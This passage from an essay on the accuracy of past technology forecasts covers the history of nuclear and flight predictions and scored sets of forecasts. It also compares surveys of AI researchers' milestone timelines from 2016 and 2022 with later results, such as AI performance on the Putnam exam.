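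Badash and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that wild newspaper stories had irritated him. They find the defence conversation hard to interpret. They also quote a letter in which he told an old friend not to worry about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible it would have happened long ago on a planet this old. "I sleep quite soundly at nights," he wrote. He had little reason to mislead a friend in private, so the letter is evidence against deliberate concealment, although he could have changed his mind later. The 1936 lecture also weakens Jenkin's argument, because a man who wanted to hide the route to atomic energy is unlikely to have pointed to it in public.

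Rutherford didn't speak for all physicists either, so citing him alone leaves out the experts who disagreed at the time. When the Associated Press asked American scientists for their reactions, three agreed with him and two did not. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". Over the next few years Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr sided with Rutherford. But in 1934 the Russian theorist Lev Landau described almost exactly what was needed, a reaction started by neutrons that releases more neutrons, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture.

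### Fermi's ten per cent

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. The uranium nucleus had split in two, a process physicists soon named fission. Szilard, by then in New York, realized at once that the fragments should emit spare neutrons. He wanted the idea kept secret from Germany and asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to speak to Fermi. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him what he meant, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

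Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium for the experiment that settled the first half of the question. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Teams in Paris and New York soon estimated that each fission released between 2 and 3.5 neutrons. The correct average is about 2.5, which is enough to keep a reaction going if not too many escape or end up in other atoms. Fermi accepted the result because he had found the neutrons too, and less than four years later he was running the first reactor.

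Fermi's 10% forecast has a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, which looks very poor. But if he were well calibrated and had given ten such ideas a 10% chance each, we should expect about one of them to work. Without the other nine forecasts, we can't tell whether he was badly calibrated or this was simply the one in ten that worked. He also kept working on the question, which people usually don't do when they believe something will never happen.

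Szilard's record is also messier than the story suggests. His first candidate for a chain reaction was beryllium, which looked promising only because someone had published a wrong mass for helium. His next was indium, which also failed. He was the one physicist who had pursued the idea for five years, but on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make the process work. Others were just then finding the missing piece, and the Berlin chemists were already puzzling over their barium. He cancelled the letter by telegram on 26 January 1939. Even in early 1939, when he expected bombs, he doubted that nuclear power would pay.

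Szilard and Fermi now appear in warnings about AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, retells their conversation. The story shows well why a 10% chance of disaster deserves attention. But people tell it because the 10% possibility came true, so it is poor evidence that 10% forecasts are usually too low.

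### Two kinds of failure, and a quotation nobody can find

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made the best-known attempt to explain such errors. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), he distinguished failure of nerve, when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't accept where they lead, from failure of imagination, when he reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital one that is still undiscovered.

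Clarke used Newcomb as an example of a failure of nerve, because the engines, wood and cloth available in 1903 were enough to build an airplane. Rutherford was missing a fact, since fission wasn't discovered until after he died in 1937. Fermi fits neither description, because his forecast of 10% allowed for undiscovered facts.

Clarke also listed inventions that people had long expected and others that no one had imagined. The unexpected ones include X-rays, according to Rule Forty Two's *Welcome to the Future*. The expected ones include cars, flying machines and telephones, but also immortality, invisibility, levitation and telepathy. Most people who doubted levitation reasoned much as Newcomb did, and so far they have been right. Clarke's labels help explain a mistaken forecast after the fact, but we can't use them to tell in advance which doubters will be wrong.

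Some of the famous misses never happened. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but no one has found a record of it. According to IBM, people garbled a remark his son made to shareholders in 1953. The company had shown the plans for a new machine to about 20 customers, expecting five orders, and got 18. The real forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four, but it covered only one expensive model on one sales trip.

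### Why a list of blunders gives no rate

Suppose 100 experts each say that a different technology will not arrive within 20 years, and ten of the technologies do. The experts were right 90% of the time, and if each had been 90% sure, ten misses is what good calibration would produce. But writers collect the ten wrong forecasts, because a technology that nobody built gives them nothing to write about. A reader who sees only those ten may conclude that experts who doubt a technology are nearly always wrong.

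The same ten stories fit very different worlds:

| Doubts that experts voiced | Technologies that arrived anyway | Share of doubts that were wrong | Share wrong in the famous list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 100% |

Only the first column distinguishes these worlds, and a list of blunders doesn't contain that column, however long the list gets.

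Newcomb's 1901 article, which was wrong about aeroplanes, also describes a doubt that is now forgotten. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to test whether explosions in the sky would bring down rain. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the attempt absurd, but the scientists were right. Newcomb also rightly objected to the argument "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", pointing out that mathematicians had looked for a way to square the circle for thousands of years before proving that there was none.

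### Technologies that came late or not at all

Anyone can also list cases where experts overestimated a technology. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over the United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to release energy under control from fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun. In December 2022 a laser experiment in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet after the laser light put in 2.05, but the lasers drew far more than that from the grid. Seventy years after Bhabha's forecast, no fusion power station sells electricity.

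Ordinary nuclear power is a famous example of experts both underestimating and overestimating a technology. It arrived sooner than Rutherford expected, then fell short of its supporters' hopes. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, spoke in 1954 of electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s American officials expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had about 100. Building costs had risen rather than fallen.

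In the 1960s airlines took out options on more than 70 Concordes, and the US government paid Boeing to develop a larger supersonic airliner, which Congress cancelled in 1971. Only 14 Concordes carried paying passengers, and the last flew in 2003, so airline passengers now cross the Atlantic more slowly than Concorde's wealthy passengers did in 1976. The aircraft worked, but its fuel bills and sonic boom left it with very few profitable routes.

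Overoptimistic forecasts make weaker stories than the flight at Kitty Hawk, which proved doubters wrong on a single day. Enthusiasts can keep postponing the date they predicted, so there is rarely a moment when they are clearly wrong. But ten hand-picked examples of delayed technologies are no better as a sample than ten examples of experts underestimating technology. To measure how often forecasts are wrong, someone has to choose a whole set of them before looking at the outcomes and score every one.

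### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published such a set in 1967. Their book *The Year 2000* lists 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to each rate all 100 forecasts from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant something that might still happen, and a 5 meant roughly "what were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

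About 45% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts passed. Cheap worldwide communication, business computers and direct satellite broadcasts scored best. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives scored worst. Kahn and Wiener also expected undersea colonies and artificial moons that would light cities at night.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, used the text to work out how confident the forecasters had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which could mean several things. But they also listed 25 less likely innovations on which they would take even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. The items on the main list were supposed to be more likely than these, so the forecasters must have given them probabilities above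 83%. If the 90 to 95% figure was their expected success rate, they allowed for 5 to 10 misses and made about 55. For comparison, Muehlhauser notes that untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answer to a hard general-knowledge question tend to be right 70 to 80% of the time.

He cautions that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, so we can't say whether 45% was a good result for the time. Some items, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit, were so vague that the judges disagreed widely. Also, a forecast that something will exist by 2000 can fail only if the thing comes late or never. Innovations that Kahn and Wiener didn't think of aren't on the list, so they can't lower the score. The score therefore measures how often enthusiasts promise too much, but hardly measures how often they overlook something.

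About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, while in every other field fewer than half were. Albright credits steady trends in computing and communications. Chips kept getting cheaper and more capable, lower costs let more people experiment, and their experiments kept the trend going. Forecasters who extended those trends in 1967 did well. Most other technologies had no such trend, and people who assumed that transport or materials would keep changing at the pace of the previous decades expected far too much.

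### Other samples scored as a whole

Kahn and Wiener were only two forecasters, but Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, led a larger review for the US Defense Department in 2012. Her team gathered hundreds of forecasts from government, industry and academic documents and checked whether and when each event had happened. Shannon Fye and colleagues reported on this line of work in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They tested nine features of a forecast and found that two affected its accuracy. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, did better than forecasts from judgement, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but experts were worse at predicting when they would happen.

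Fye and colleagues also found that the forecasts were about as likely to put an event too late as too early. The direction of the error matters most for a warning based on surprise. If experts were generally slow to see technology coming, a sample that nobody had picked to make that point should have had clearly more late dates than early ones.

Military forecasts have proved more accurate. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018), both of the US Army's research laboratory, asked experts to assess forecasts that various writers had made in the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. The experts rated the overall accuracy as quite high. As with Albright's list, forecasts about gathering and processing information were more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, such as better armour or new kinds of explosive. The military forecasts' overall accuracy may be partly because armies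 pay for much of the equipment that their planners predict and buy it over decades, so a well-informed writer in 1995 could find some of the equipment of 2020 already in the budget.

In 2022, two writers who had both examined records disputed the same question. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* to answer people who dismiss all long-range forecasting as hopeless. He reported scores that the consultancy Arb Research had given to the factual predictions of three science-fiction writers. With ambiguous cases left out, Isaac Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 24%. Their combined figure is 43%, close to Kahn and Wiener's. Karnofsky thought the three writers' record respectable for forecasts made decades ahead.

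Dan Luu, a software engineer, replied in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He graded well-known futurists, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and found that they were typically right 10% of the time or less. He also argued that the scores behind Karnofsky's essay were too generous. He found that people who knew a field in detail and reviewed their own mistakes did much better than people who applied one big idea to everything.

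Much of the gap between 43% and 10% comes from different standards for counting a forecast as correct, so each figure should be quoted with the standard behind it. Kahn and Wiener's top-rated forecast was for inexpensive, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". A generous judge would mark it correct, but a strict judge who asks how inexpensive, for whom and by what year may find no clear prediction. Luu is right that a vague success tells us little about skill. But a strict judge can also fail a forecaster who was ten years early about something important, which is too harsh if the question is whether anyone saw it coming.

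### Where experts were too slow

Energy costs are the clearest case of a whole group of experts leaning in one direction. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) collected cost forecasts for six technologies that energy experts had earlier given to researchers, including the experts' ranges, and compared them with actual costs in 2019. They also tested two simple formulas on the same data. One assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. The other, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If a product gets 20% cheaper with each doubling, ten doublings reduce its cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original.

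The formulas' ranges contained the real 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the formulas' middle estimates were closer. But all the methods, including the formulas, underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. The researchers suspect that government policy and growing markets sped up the whole energy sector in a way the past data couldn't show.

The largest miss was on solar panels. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) gathered 2,905 projections from the computer models that governments use to plan climate policy. The average projection was for solar costs to fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none was for a fall of as much as 6% a year. Costs fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual fall makes a product 23% cheaper, while a 15% annual fall makes it 80% cheaper. Almost every forecast was wrong in the same direction, as we would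 expect from a real bias.

The pattern doesn't extend to all clean energy. Nuclear construction got more expensive, and forecasters in a 2022 tournament expected hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did. Manufacturers make solar panels by the million and get many chances to improve them, while a reactor or capture plant is a large construction project that offers one chance every few years.

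### How often progress jumps

People who warn about AI often say that it will arrive suddenly, which is different from saying that it will arrive early. A technology can beat every forecast by improving steadily at a rate that forecasters underestimated, as solar panels did, whereas a sudden change departs from the technology's own past trend.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the largest surveys of AI researchers, has tried to count such breaks. Katja Grace summarized the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The group took 37 measures of technology, such as the height of the tallest building or the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, fitted each one's earlier trend, and calculated how many years of progress at that rate each new record represented. If bridges had been getting a metre longer each year and a new one was 120 metres longer than the last, it would count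 as a 120-year jump.

Ten events produced jumps of more than 100 years that held up when the researchers checked the data. They include the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic in 1858, the first nonstop flight across it in 1919, the nuclear bomb in 1945, and a ceramic in 1987 that superconducts at a much higher temperature than earlier materials. More than 50 other events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

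These figures probably overstate how common jumps are. The group chose many of the measures because somebody had suggested they might contain a jump. A list of blunders has the same selection bias, but here the researchers acknowledged it and also counted the trends where they found no jump. Several of the measures cover centuries, so large jumps are rare even in the measures that contain them.

A jump in a measure isn't always a jump in its effects. The 1858 transatlantic cable carried messages for about three weeks before it failed, and a lasting replacement took eight years. A jump also doesn't always surprise the people closest to it. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of some 15,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3,400 times its own weight. Explosives had improved slowly for centuries before that, so the bomb appears on a graph as a sudden jump. But physicists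 had known since 1939 that such a bomb might be possible, and thousands of people had spent years building it. It surprised the public largely because governments had kept it secret.

### The base rate a warning should start from

In sets of forecasts that weren't picked for how they turned out, experts and futurists have very often been wrong about the long-range future, and fewer than half the predictions on a typical confident list have come true. That is a good reason to widen the range of dates around any expert's forecast, but not to move the whole range earlier. Fye and colleagues scored timing across many technologies and found that forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late. The errors in long lists of promised inventions, such as Kahn and Wiener's, came mostly from expecting too much.

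The field matters more than whether the speaker is an expert. If an engineer gives 2040 as her median date for a new machine and we know nothing else about it, the mixed record gives us no reason to move the date. If the machine is a small mass-produced device whose cost has fallen steadily for a decade, the solar record is a reason to expect it sooner. If it still needs an undiscovered process, or if each one is a building that takes ten years to finish, the records of fusion and nuclear power are reasons to expect it later. A warning that quotes only Newcomb and Rutherford doesn't establish which of these cases its subject resembles.

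## Checking AI forecasts made from 1957 to 2022

The AI forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s that people still quote predicted much faster progress than occurred. In 1957, Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and he published the forecast with Allen Newell the next year. It was 30 years too early. Simon also expected computers to write music that critics admired by 1967. He and Newell had written some of the first AI programs, so they knew the technology as well as anyone.

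### The founders' forecasts

Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts of many early predictions for a review separate from his study of *The Year 2000*. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the most precise dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before 2000. By 1970 his date was about 1994, give or take ten years. He had moved his central date 15 years later in the 11 years since his first guess, but it was still much too early.

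Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". If a generation is 30 years, that forecast had failed by 1997. A bolder forecast attributed to him probably isn't his and shouldn't be counted against him. In 1970 Brad Darrach, a reporter for *Life* magazine, quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Another researcher in the article complained of imaginary quotations, and Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

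Simon's other famous forecast was that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". He wrote it in 1960, though people often date it to a 1965 book in which he reprinted it. Taken literally, it was wrong by decades. But in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs with rough physical surroundings or face-to-face service, so he wasn't predicting that machines would replace everyone.

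Other computer scientists were less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American researchers in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* looks at six public predictions from before 1980. The median prediction in the whole collection put AI 30 years away, and all six put it closer. Six predictions drawn at random would all fall below the median less than 2% of the time (½⁶ ≈ 1.6%), so the well-known early forecasts came from unusually hopeful people.

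Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to write their views down, but he found some sceptical statements. At a panel in 1961, Minsky and his fellow pioneer John McCarthy tried to win over John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future".

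The failures made the field cautious. Muehlhauser points out that one large collection contains only three published predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. Companies spent billions of dollars on AI in the 1980s, but mostly on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn that inflated hopes could end in disaster. Researchers promised human-level AI mainly between 1956 and 1973, not in every decade, and many of their successors deliberately avoided making such promises.

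### Dreyfus on pace and on chess

The best-known critic of the early optimism was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He argued that people don't think by following explicit rules, so programs made of such rules would do well on simple problems and then stall. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's argument to be poor but found it largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". AI researchers hardly replied at the time, and when they did, they often misstated his argument. Armstrong and colleagues made his criticism one of their five case studies.

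Dreyfus was wrong about chess. He thought that strong players see at once which part of the board matters and that counting out moves couldn't replace this ability. In 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him, and 30 years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by counting out moves. Hofstadter made much the same mistake. Dreyfus tended to write that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running hand-written rules. That narrower claim held up well for language and vision, where progress eventually came from programs that learn. It was still wrong for chess, because people wrote most of Deep Blue's rules by hand.

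In 1965, Dreyfus was a better guide than Simon to the next 20 years of AI, but a worse guide to the next 60 for anyone who took "impossible" literally. Correctly predicting how fast one method will progress doesn't show that a forecaster knows the limits of what computers can do.

### Twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 statements about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. If a predictor gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

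The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of 50 years were common. Predictors most often expected AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled as expert, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that 20 years is soon enough to make the work sound important and late enough that nobody will check during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala also found no support for the joke that experts expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

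Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this result came from a misread spreadsheet. The column that supposedly marked experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and Good and Ray Kurzweil appeared on both sides of it. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

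| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working towards AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The cluster remains, but it is much weaker among ordinary AI researchers than among people who had chosen to work on AGI. The sample was also narrow, since Muehlhauser traced about 70% of an edited version to the early AI scientists, one circle of futurists and one series of interviews. People who volunteer a prediction in public may also be unusually hopeful. AI Impacts (2015) found that their predicted dates were roughly a decade earlier than those from surveys.

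A page listed in AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* concluded from evidence like this that AI experts were probably expecting human-level AI too soon, perhaps by decades, because optimists are more likely to enter the field. Nobody can check that conclusion until human-level AI arrives. But a reader who applied it in 2015 to forecasts of every AI milestone would have moved the dates later, and several important milestones then came earlier than forecast.

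### Go

Go has far more possible positions than chess, and for decades the best programs lost to strong amateurs. In 2014 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a professional who had given it a four-stone head start. Coulom guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top player on equal terms, but added that he didn't like making predictions. In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

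Like Wilbur Wright, Coulom was working on the problem himself and judged it by the method he had. His program, Crazy Stone, chose moves by playing out thousands of partly random games from each position. AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks that had learned which moves and positions looked promising. We can't say how badly calibrated Coulom was, because he gave no probabilities. Even if ten years was his median estimate, he could have thought there was a fair chance it would take only two.

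Two months after Lee's defeat, a survey asked researchers about a harder task: beating the best Go players with a program that has practised only as much as they have. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* estimates that Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games in his life, while AlphaGo had played about 100 million against itself, or 2,000 times as many.

### What 352 researchers expected in 2016

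That survey is the best record of what the field expected before the rise of language models. Katja Grace and her colleagues emailed all 1,634 authors they could reach from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) answered in May and June 2016. The email didn't mention the survey's subject, so people with strong views about the future of AI had no special reason to reply. Each respondent saw a random selection of questions, and at least 24 people estimated a date for each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller.

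Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median dates with events up to the middle of 2023. By his count, six milestones had come early and six late, about what we would expect from unbiased forecasters. AI could write simple Python programs and answer open-ended questions well four or five years before the median dates of 2026, but it was late to phone banking and laundry. Only one result fell outside the range between the years to which respondents gave a 10% and a 90% chance. AI had not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, although respondents had been 90% sure that it would have by then.

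Alexander, a writer and psychiatrist, calls his grading "hard and subjective", and the count of early milestones depends on some choices. His first table marks transcribing speech and showing a filmed scene from a new angle as reached early, but his later tables mark both as not yet reached. Without them, only four milestones came early. Using the dates in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* would raise the count. Alexander says researchers expected a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year he judges that AI wrote one. The paper gives 2026, because it also averages in people who answered a differently worded question. By its dates, the essay came three years early, and phone banking wasn't expected until 2024.

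A separate scoring supports the conclusion that the researchers had no strong bias. Levermore (2023) judged that they had expected nine milestones by then and that AI had met ten. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so they got the general pace about right. They were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. If Levermore scored all 32 milestones, someone who knew only that ten would be met and gave each a probability of 10/32 would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the researchers.

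### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions again between 12 June and 3 August 2022. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses from about 4,271 researchers, or 17%. By Alexander's count, AI reached nine milestones earlier than these respondents expected and none later. It reached eight of the nine before the year by which respondents gave it a 10% chance of doing so, which put them outside what Alexander calls the 90% interval.

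The count of "none late" is almost uninformative because no milestone had had time to be late. The earliest median date in the new survey was 2024, for Angry Birds, and Alexander was writing in June 2023. The eight very early arrivals are a better measure. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, we would expect about three of the 32 milestones ever to arrive so early, but eight did within a year.

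Three of the nine milestones had already been met when the survey went out. The poker program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019, and all three judges whose verdicts Alexander used agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 respondents gave that milestone a median date of 2027. AI had also already written simple sorting programs and classified unfamiliar objects, which respondents expected in 2025. Perhaps they hadn't heard about these results, or perhaps they assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already done.

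The second explanation can't account for five of the milestones. The judges decided that ChatGPT met them when it came out that November, less than four months after the survey closed, but respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. A stricter panel might have counted fewer as met. Two of the five required AI to find answers on the internet and give them better than an expert would, but the first ChatGPT couldn't search the web and often made facts up. Still, the respondents seem to have known little about which tasks AI was close to doing. The correlation between the order they expected and the order in which AI met the milestones was only 0.1 to 0.2.

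Oddly, the field did worse in 2022 than in 2016, despite six more years of evidence. Alexander explains this by saying that many respondents have no worked-out model and pick a number of years that sounds right, such as six for a moderately hard task. In 2016 that number happened to be about right. The median milestone's forecast date moved three years later between the surveys, half the six-year shift that repeating the same number of years would have produced. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. But that survey reworded many of the questions, and small changes in wording have large effects in these surveys.

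### When one question gets two answers

The 2016 survey asked some researchers when HLMI, which covers every task, would arrive, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 and of machines doing every occupation by 2138.

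The gap between those dates does not reflect a change in technology. The people asked about occupations had just estimated when particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, could be automated, and may have been thinking of everything such a job involves. "Every task" is easier to imagine in the abstract. Alexander suspects that few respondents had thought about the question in these terms before, so the wording strongly influenced their answers.

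Asking for probabilities instead of years also produces later dates, as Adamczewski (2024) shows in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, using raw answers from the 2023 repeat of the survey. Researchers who were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving typically said 20. Those who were asked for the chance that it would arrive within 20 years typically said 30%, and they reached 50% only at 40 years. For occupations, the first group typically said 70 years, while the second gave a chance of only 10% within 50 years.

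The respondents' backgrounds mattered about as much. In 2016, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference.

Showing that experts have brought forward their date for human-level AI requires comparing answers to the same question in the same form. Between 2016 and 2022, the date experts gave on the tasks question moved only from 2061 to 2059. Comparing the 2016 answer about occupations with the 2022 answer about tasks would wrongly suggest that the date had moved forward by 79 years.

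### The Putnam exam and publishable theorems

The 2016 respondents put mathematics among the last milestones. Alexander's table gives their median dates as 2051 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a six-hour exam for North American undergraduates, and 2066 for proving theorems good enough for top journals. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives about 2050 and 2060 for the same milestones. By 2022 the medians had shifted earlier, to 2027 and 2037, much larger changes than for most other milestones.

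The 2025 Putnam exam took place on 6 December. An official proctor sent the problems to the company Axiom as each part began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that its program AxiomProver solved all 12 problems without human help, eight of them within the exam time. It solved the other four over the following days (Zhao 2026, *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*). The program wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the result doesn't depend on a marker's leniency. Another system, built on general-purpose language models, has since also solved all 12.

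Whether this met the milestone on the day depends on whether the time limit for human entrants applies, since the survey set none. The Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) gives the best human score as 110 points out of 120 and the median as 2. Eight complete solutions are worth 80 points and twelve are worth 120. Either way, the 2016 respondents missed by about 25 years and the 2022 respondents by one or two.

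The theorem milestone is harder to settle. Its full wording requires AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. Alexander's table shortens this to proving new theorems of similar difficulty, which AI had done by mid-2026, 40 years before the median date. No panel has ruled on the full version. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After news that AI had proved dozens of theorems, the prediction seemed to have failed, but on a closer look the case was "a bit more ambiguous". Even if AI needs ten more years to meet the full wording, it will do so more than 20 years before the median date.

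| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Outcome | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | Three judges, for Alexander |
| High-school history essay | 2023 or 2026 | 2025 | 2023 | Alexander |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | December 2025 | Lean's proof checker; result announced by Axiom |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | Difficulty reached by 2026, full wording undecided | No panel |
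| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 | Alexander |

The 2023 check could not have caught the misses on mathematics. A milestone forecast for well after 2023 could only count as a miss by then if it had come early, and the two in mathematics had not happened yet. The 2016 forecasts looked well balanced in 2023 but now look too slow. They were fairly good for tasks a few years away and very bad for the tasks that respondents thought were hardest.

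### Steinhardt's contest

Forecasters with money at stake also underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics, though earlier results had given them little reason to expect that they would. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

The next month Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. They had to predict the best score that any AI would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH consists of competition problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other two test whether AI can recognize actions in videos, and whether it can still classify images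 after someone has altered them to fool it. The first results were:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video actions | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Progress on altered images, the only test of robustness, was slower than they expected.

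The miss on MATH looks so large partly because of when the question closed. Google's model Minerva reached 50.3% that same day. The record until then had been about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic. But the closing date doesn't explain why Minerva almost reached their June 2025 forecast of 52% three years early. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high.

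Weak incentives may have played a part, since the prizes came to about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had paid a group of forecasters with a strong record about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH in 2026, with no such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

A year later, Steinhardt (2023) scored a second round of forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in*. He had published his own in July 2022, after seeing the first results, listing the improvements he expected and how much each would add. The MATH record in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters, who had an extra month and could read his reasoning, did well on MATH, but their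 MMLU forecast was again far too low. Two benchmarks are a small sample, but they show that some forecasters can correct a large miss within a year, while others may correct too little after seeing the same miss.

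## Scoring the tournaments and expert panels since 2022

Steinhardt's contest covered only AI. Participants in a larger exercise that began in June 2022 made predictions about energy, weapons and disease as well as AI, so their results can show whether they underestimated AI in particular or technology in general.

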